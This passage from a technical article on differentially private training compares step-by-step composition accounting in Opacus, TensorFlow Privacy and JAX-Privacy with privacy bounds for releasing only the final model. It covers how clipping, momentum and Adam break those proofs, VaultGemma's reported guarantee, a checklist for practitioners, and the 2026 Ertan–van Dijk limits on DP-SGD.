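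The closed formula also requires many directions per step. With a million parameters, 10,000 records, δ = 10⁻⁵, C = βD/2 and β = 10m, the minimum is about 18,000, and each direction takes two evaluations of the loss on every record. With β = 2m the minimum is still over 500, while the leading private method uses one direction.

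## Why do training systems still count every step?

The three main libraries for private training, Opacus, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX-Privacy, all compute ε by composition rather than using a bound for the final model.

### How the libraries compute ε

Opacus, Meta's library for PyTorch, keeps a list of training steps. In Meta's *Source code for opacus.accountants.rdp*, each entry holds the noise multiplier (the noise divided by the clipping threshold), the sampling rate, and the number of consecutive steps that had those values. To find ε, the program computes a Rényi bound for each entry at 151 orders between 1.1 and 63. It adds the bounds at each order, converts each total to an ε, and keeps the lowest. Opacus' *Privacy Engine* lists two alternatives, one using GDP and one that tracks the privacy loss numerically. Both also compose the steps.

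TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement* requires the number of records, the batch size, the number of passes, the noise multiplier and δ. The function adds up Rényi bounds by default, and its report describes the guarantee as covering all checkpoints as well as the final model. It replaced an older function that returned only ε. One reason for the change, according to TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy*, is that the older function assumed independent sampling, which trainers rarely use.

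JAX-Privacy represents DP-SGD as the composition of identical sampled Gaussian steps, one per iteration. In an example from DeepMind's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting* (2026), 512 steps with a noise multiplier of 3 and a sampling probability of 0.1 give an ε of 3.77 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A trainer who wants an ε of 2 with the same noise has to stop after 155 steps.

The library's "single release" accountant doesn't assume that the intermediate models are secret either. According to DeepMind's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.analysis* (2025), this accountant is for DP-FTRL, a family of methods that correlate the noise between steps, and it treats the whole run as one Gaussian release. That release contains the full sequence of noisy outputs, not only the final model.

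None of these DP-SGD calculations takes the step size, the smoothness of the loss or the diameter of the allowed set as an input, so the libraries couldn't check whether a user's training meets the conditions of the theorems for the final model.

### What a large private model reports

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still uses it as its privately pretrained model. Google reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The privacy accounting assumes that an observer sees the noisy gradient sum from every step.

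The guarantee has limits that the value of ε doesn't reflect. It protects a single sequence, not a person or a document, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences (n), so δ is slightly above 1/n, although the usual advice is to keep it far below that.

Much of this ε may depend on seeing every step. A given sequence enters about four of the 100,000 batches. A rough calculation shows that the ε of 2 comes from very rare events, in which the noise at one of those four steps points about 6.5 standard deviations in the direction of the sequence's gradient. Someone who sees that step can recognise the sequence's contribution, but in the final model the noise from all the other steps would hide it. If every loss were linear and the step size constant, as in the heuristic discussed with the audits,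 four uses would shift the final model by about 2% of the standard deviation of the accumulated noise, giving an ε of about 0.1. Nobody has proved a similar result for a real language model.

A valid bound of that kind would let Google train with less noise, and the noise hurts the model's performance. VaultGemma scores 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size.

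### What ordinary training breaks

*Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-sampled DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, a version of Kong and Ribero's paper, notes that most users care only about the final model, but the theorems need strong assumptions that most implementations don't satisfy. A neural network's non-convex loss is the most obvious violation. Even with a convex loss, several ordinary parts of a training system can invalidate the proof.

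Clipping can make a gradient step move two models apart, even when the same step without clipping would be a contraction. Suppose the loss is the convex function (w₁² + 10w₂²)/2, whose gradient is (w₁, 10w₂), and gradients are clipped to length 1. The clipped gradient is (0.71, 0.71) at the model (2, 0.2) and (0.64, 0.77) at (2.5, 0.3). Both components of the unclipped gradient are larger at the second model, but the second component grows faster, so the first is smaller after clipping. As in the earlier example with three classes, the clipped gradient is not the gradient of any convex loss. A step of size 0.1 increases the distance between the two models from 0.510 to 0.515.

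Generalised linear models are an exception. Their loss has the form φ(⟨w, x⟩), where φ is a convex function and x is the record's feature vector, so the gradient φ′(⟨w, x⟩)x lies along x. Clipping the gradient to norm C only limits φ′ to the range from −C/‖x‖ to C/‖x‖. Because φ is convex, φ′ never decreases, and this remains true after clipping. The clipped gradient is therefore the gradient of a convex loss at least as smooth as the original.

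This exception requires the trainer to clip each record's gradient separately, before adding the gradient of any penalty. Some systems save memory by averaging the gradients over a small group of records, called a microbatch, and clipping the average. The loss in the example above is the sum of the squared losses of two records with one non-zero feature each. Clipping the sum of their gradients was unsafe, although it would have been safe to clip each one separately.

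Many optimisers use momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients, u ← γu + g + Z, and updates the model with w ← w − ηu. A record's gradient therefore keeps moving the model long after the step that used it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two runs have the same model, but their stored updates ηu differ by 1. On a flat loss, the next step moves the models apart by 0.9, the one after adds 0.81, and the total distance approaches 9. The distance between models is no longer enough to apply the contraction lemma, because the hidden state now includes u.

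Momentum doesn't necessarily weaken the protection much. For linear losses with 100 steps remaining, the Rényi divergence with γ = 0.9 is just 16% higher than without momentum, counting only the noise from the record's own step onwards. But a general proof would need a distance over w and u together that no step increases. It would also have to handle each draw of noise entering both w and u, since a single draw can't hide separate gaps in the two. Chan and colleagues solved similar problems for ADMM, but their solution doesn't automatically apply to momentum.

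Adam, a popular optimiser, adapts its step sizes by dividing each coordinate of the update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. This average usually keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so a squared gradient still has 37% of its initial weight after 1,000 steps. Replacing one record therefore changes the step sizes for a long time, and the runs with and without the replacement no longer apply the same map when they process the same data. If each coordinate had a fixed step size, rescaling the distance would restore the contraction, but Adam's scaling changes at every step.

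Composition still applies to these methods because they only process noisy gradients, which the analysis already assumes are public. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) uses this argument to show that an optimiser with momentum and adaptive scaling has the same privacy guarantee as DP-SGD. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the argument to clipping thresholds that depend on earlier steps, provided that the noise stays proportional to the threshold. In *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026), each step also computes gradients at several recent models and averages them before clipping, without increasing the privacy loss under composition. Each of these changes would require a new proof to bound the privacy loss of the final model.

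Suppose a record is used only once, in a single pass, and the trainer publishes some of the intermediate models. The divisor in the 2018 theorem is then only the number of steps from the record's use to the next published model. Models published after that add nothing to the privacy loss, just as when users pass a model around.

In the earlier example with 10,000 records and σ = 10, publishing every thousandth model raises the first record's ε from 0.0096 to 0.030 and leaves ten records, instead of one, with an ε of 0.98. The same reasoning applies to an average of the models. If the average begins 1,000 steps after a record is used, those steps still protect the record. If the average includes the model from the record's own step, this argument gives only the composition bound, and we have already seen an average that lost most of the amplification. With many passes, the record is used again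 and each pass can reveal more.

According to *Recycling Scraps* (2022), developers of private models usually deploy only the final checkpoint, although the composition bound in their privacy analyses would let them use every checkpoint. The paper combines checkpoints to improve accuracy. A trainer can generally either do this or try to prove a lower ε for releasing only the final model, but not both.

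### When can a practitioner use the result?

The theorem applies most simply to a convex model, such as logistic regression, trained with plain noisy SGD. It also applies to a frozen neural network with a trainable linear last layer. The network turns each record into a fixed feature vector, so training the last layer is ordinary logistic regression. The theorem protects only the records used to train the last layer. If the data used to train the frozen network is private, it needs a separate guarantee.

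With more than two classes, clipping can break convexity, but the trainer can make clipping unnecessary by scaling every feature vector to length at most 1. The gradient of the multi-class logistic loss then has length at most √2, so clipping at √2 would never change it. The loss is also 1/2-smooth, so a gradient step with any step size up to 4 is a contraction.

Fine-tuning more of the network usually makes the loss non-convex. A common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to them. Even with one number in each matrix, a loss such as (ab − 1)² isn't convex. It is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 at the midpoint, a = b = 0.

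A strong penalty on large parameters makes the bound level off sooner. For example, two-class logistic regression with features of length at most 1, full batches, m = 0.01 and η = 4 has c = 0.96. After 200 steps, the exact formula by Bok, Su and Altschuler gives a μ half as large as composition does, so the trainer can halve the noise. After 1,000 steps, the noise can be 4.5 times smaller. But 200 steps already shrink the effect of the starting point by a factor of about 3,500, so few trainers would have a reason to continue to 1,000.

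Before reporting a bound for the final model, a practitioner should verify the following:

1. Only the last model leaves the system. Checkpoints, averages, and training curves computed from private records stay secret, and nobody chooses the stopping time by looking at the intermediate models.
2. Each record's loss is convex and β-smooth, with β calculated from a limit that the code enforces, such as the length of the feature vectors.
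3. Clipping either never changes a gradient or acts on single records of a generalised linear model, before the penalty.
4. The optimiser is plain SGD with fresh Gaussian noise, and its step sizes are fixed in advance and no larger than 2/β.
5. For a bound that stops growing, the code projects the model onto a convex set of known diameter, or the loss is strongly convex.
6. The batches follow the order or sampling method that the theorem assumes, and neighbouring datasets have the same definition throughout.

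The practitioner should also compute the ordinary ε with sampling and composition. Both this bound and the one from amplification by iteration are valid when their assumptions hold, so the practitioner can report the lower one. In short runs with random batches, the ordinary bound will often be lower.

### Do the 2026 limits on DP-SGD apply to the final model?

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that DP-SGD cannot combine very low noise with strong privacy. They measure privacy loss by κ, the largest distance between the tradeoff curve and the straight line for perfect privacy. The best attacker's two error rates then add up to 1 − √2 · κ, compared with 1 for guessing. For one pass over shuffled data in M steps, with σ in units of the clipping threshold, they show that

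σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

Their attacker knows all the other records and sees every noisy update. The attacker subtracts the other records' gradients from each of the M updates, which leaves only noise, except that if training used the target record, one remainder also contains its gradient. The attacker then looks at the largest remainder. The largest of M standard Gaussian draws rarely exceeds √(2 ln M), so when 1/σ is at least that large, the step that used the record tends to stand out. The attacker then detects at least half of the used records, with a false-positive rate of at most 1/√(4π ln M).

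For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold for σ is 0.29. At this noise level, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, a ResNet-18 trained for ten passes reached 40% accuracy with the noise and clipping, compared with 80% without them. Part of that drop may come from the training settings, which they tuned without noise. The drop was smaller with batches of 512, where accuracy after 25 passes was 62% instead of 80%.

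The limit is also less restrictive than the title suggests. For 100,000 steps, the threshold is a noise multiplier of 0.21, about a third of VaultGemma's. The limit mainly rules out noise levels that are already too low to give a reasonable ε under ordinary accounting.

The proof doesn't apply when the trainer releases only the final model, because the attacker has no separate steps to compare. For linear losses, the theorem's conclusion is also false in this case. The final model contains one contribution of size 1 and accumulated noise of standard deviation σ√M, so μ = 1/(σ√M). At M = 390 and σ = 0.29, μ is 0.175 and κ is about 0.05, far below the 0.31 that the theorem requires when every update is visible. The corresponding ε is about 0.6 instead of at least 19.5. These values barely change when σ is slightly below the threshold, so no version of the theorem can hold for the final model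 under every loss.

Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the attacker's full view of the updates rather than to DP-SGD as an algorithm. But Annamalai's counterexample shows that for some losses, hiding the updates doesn't remove the limit.
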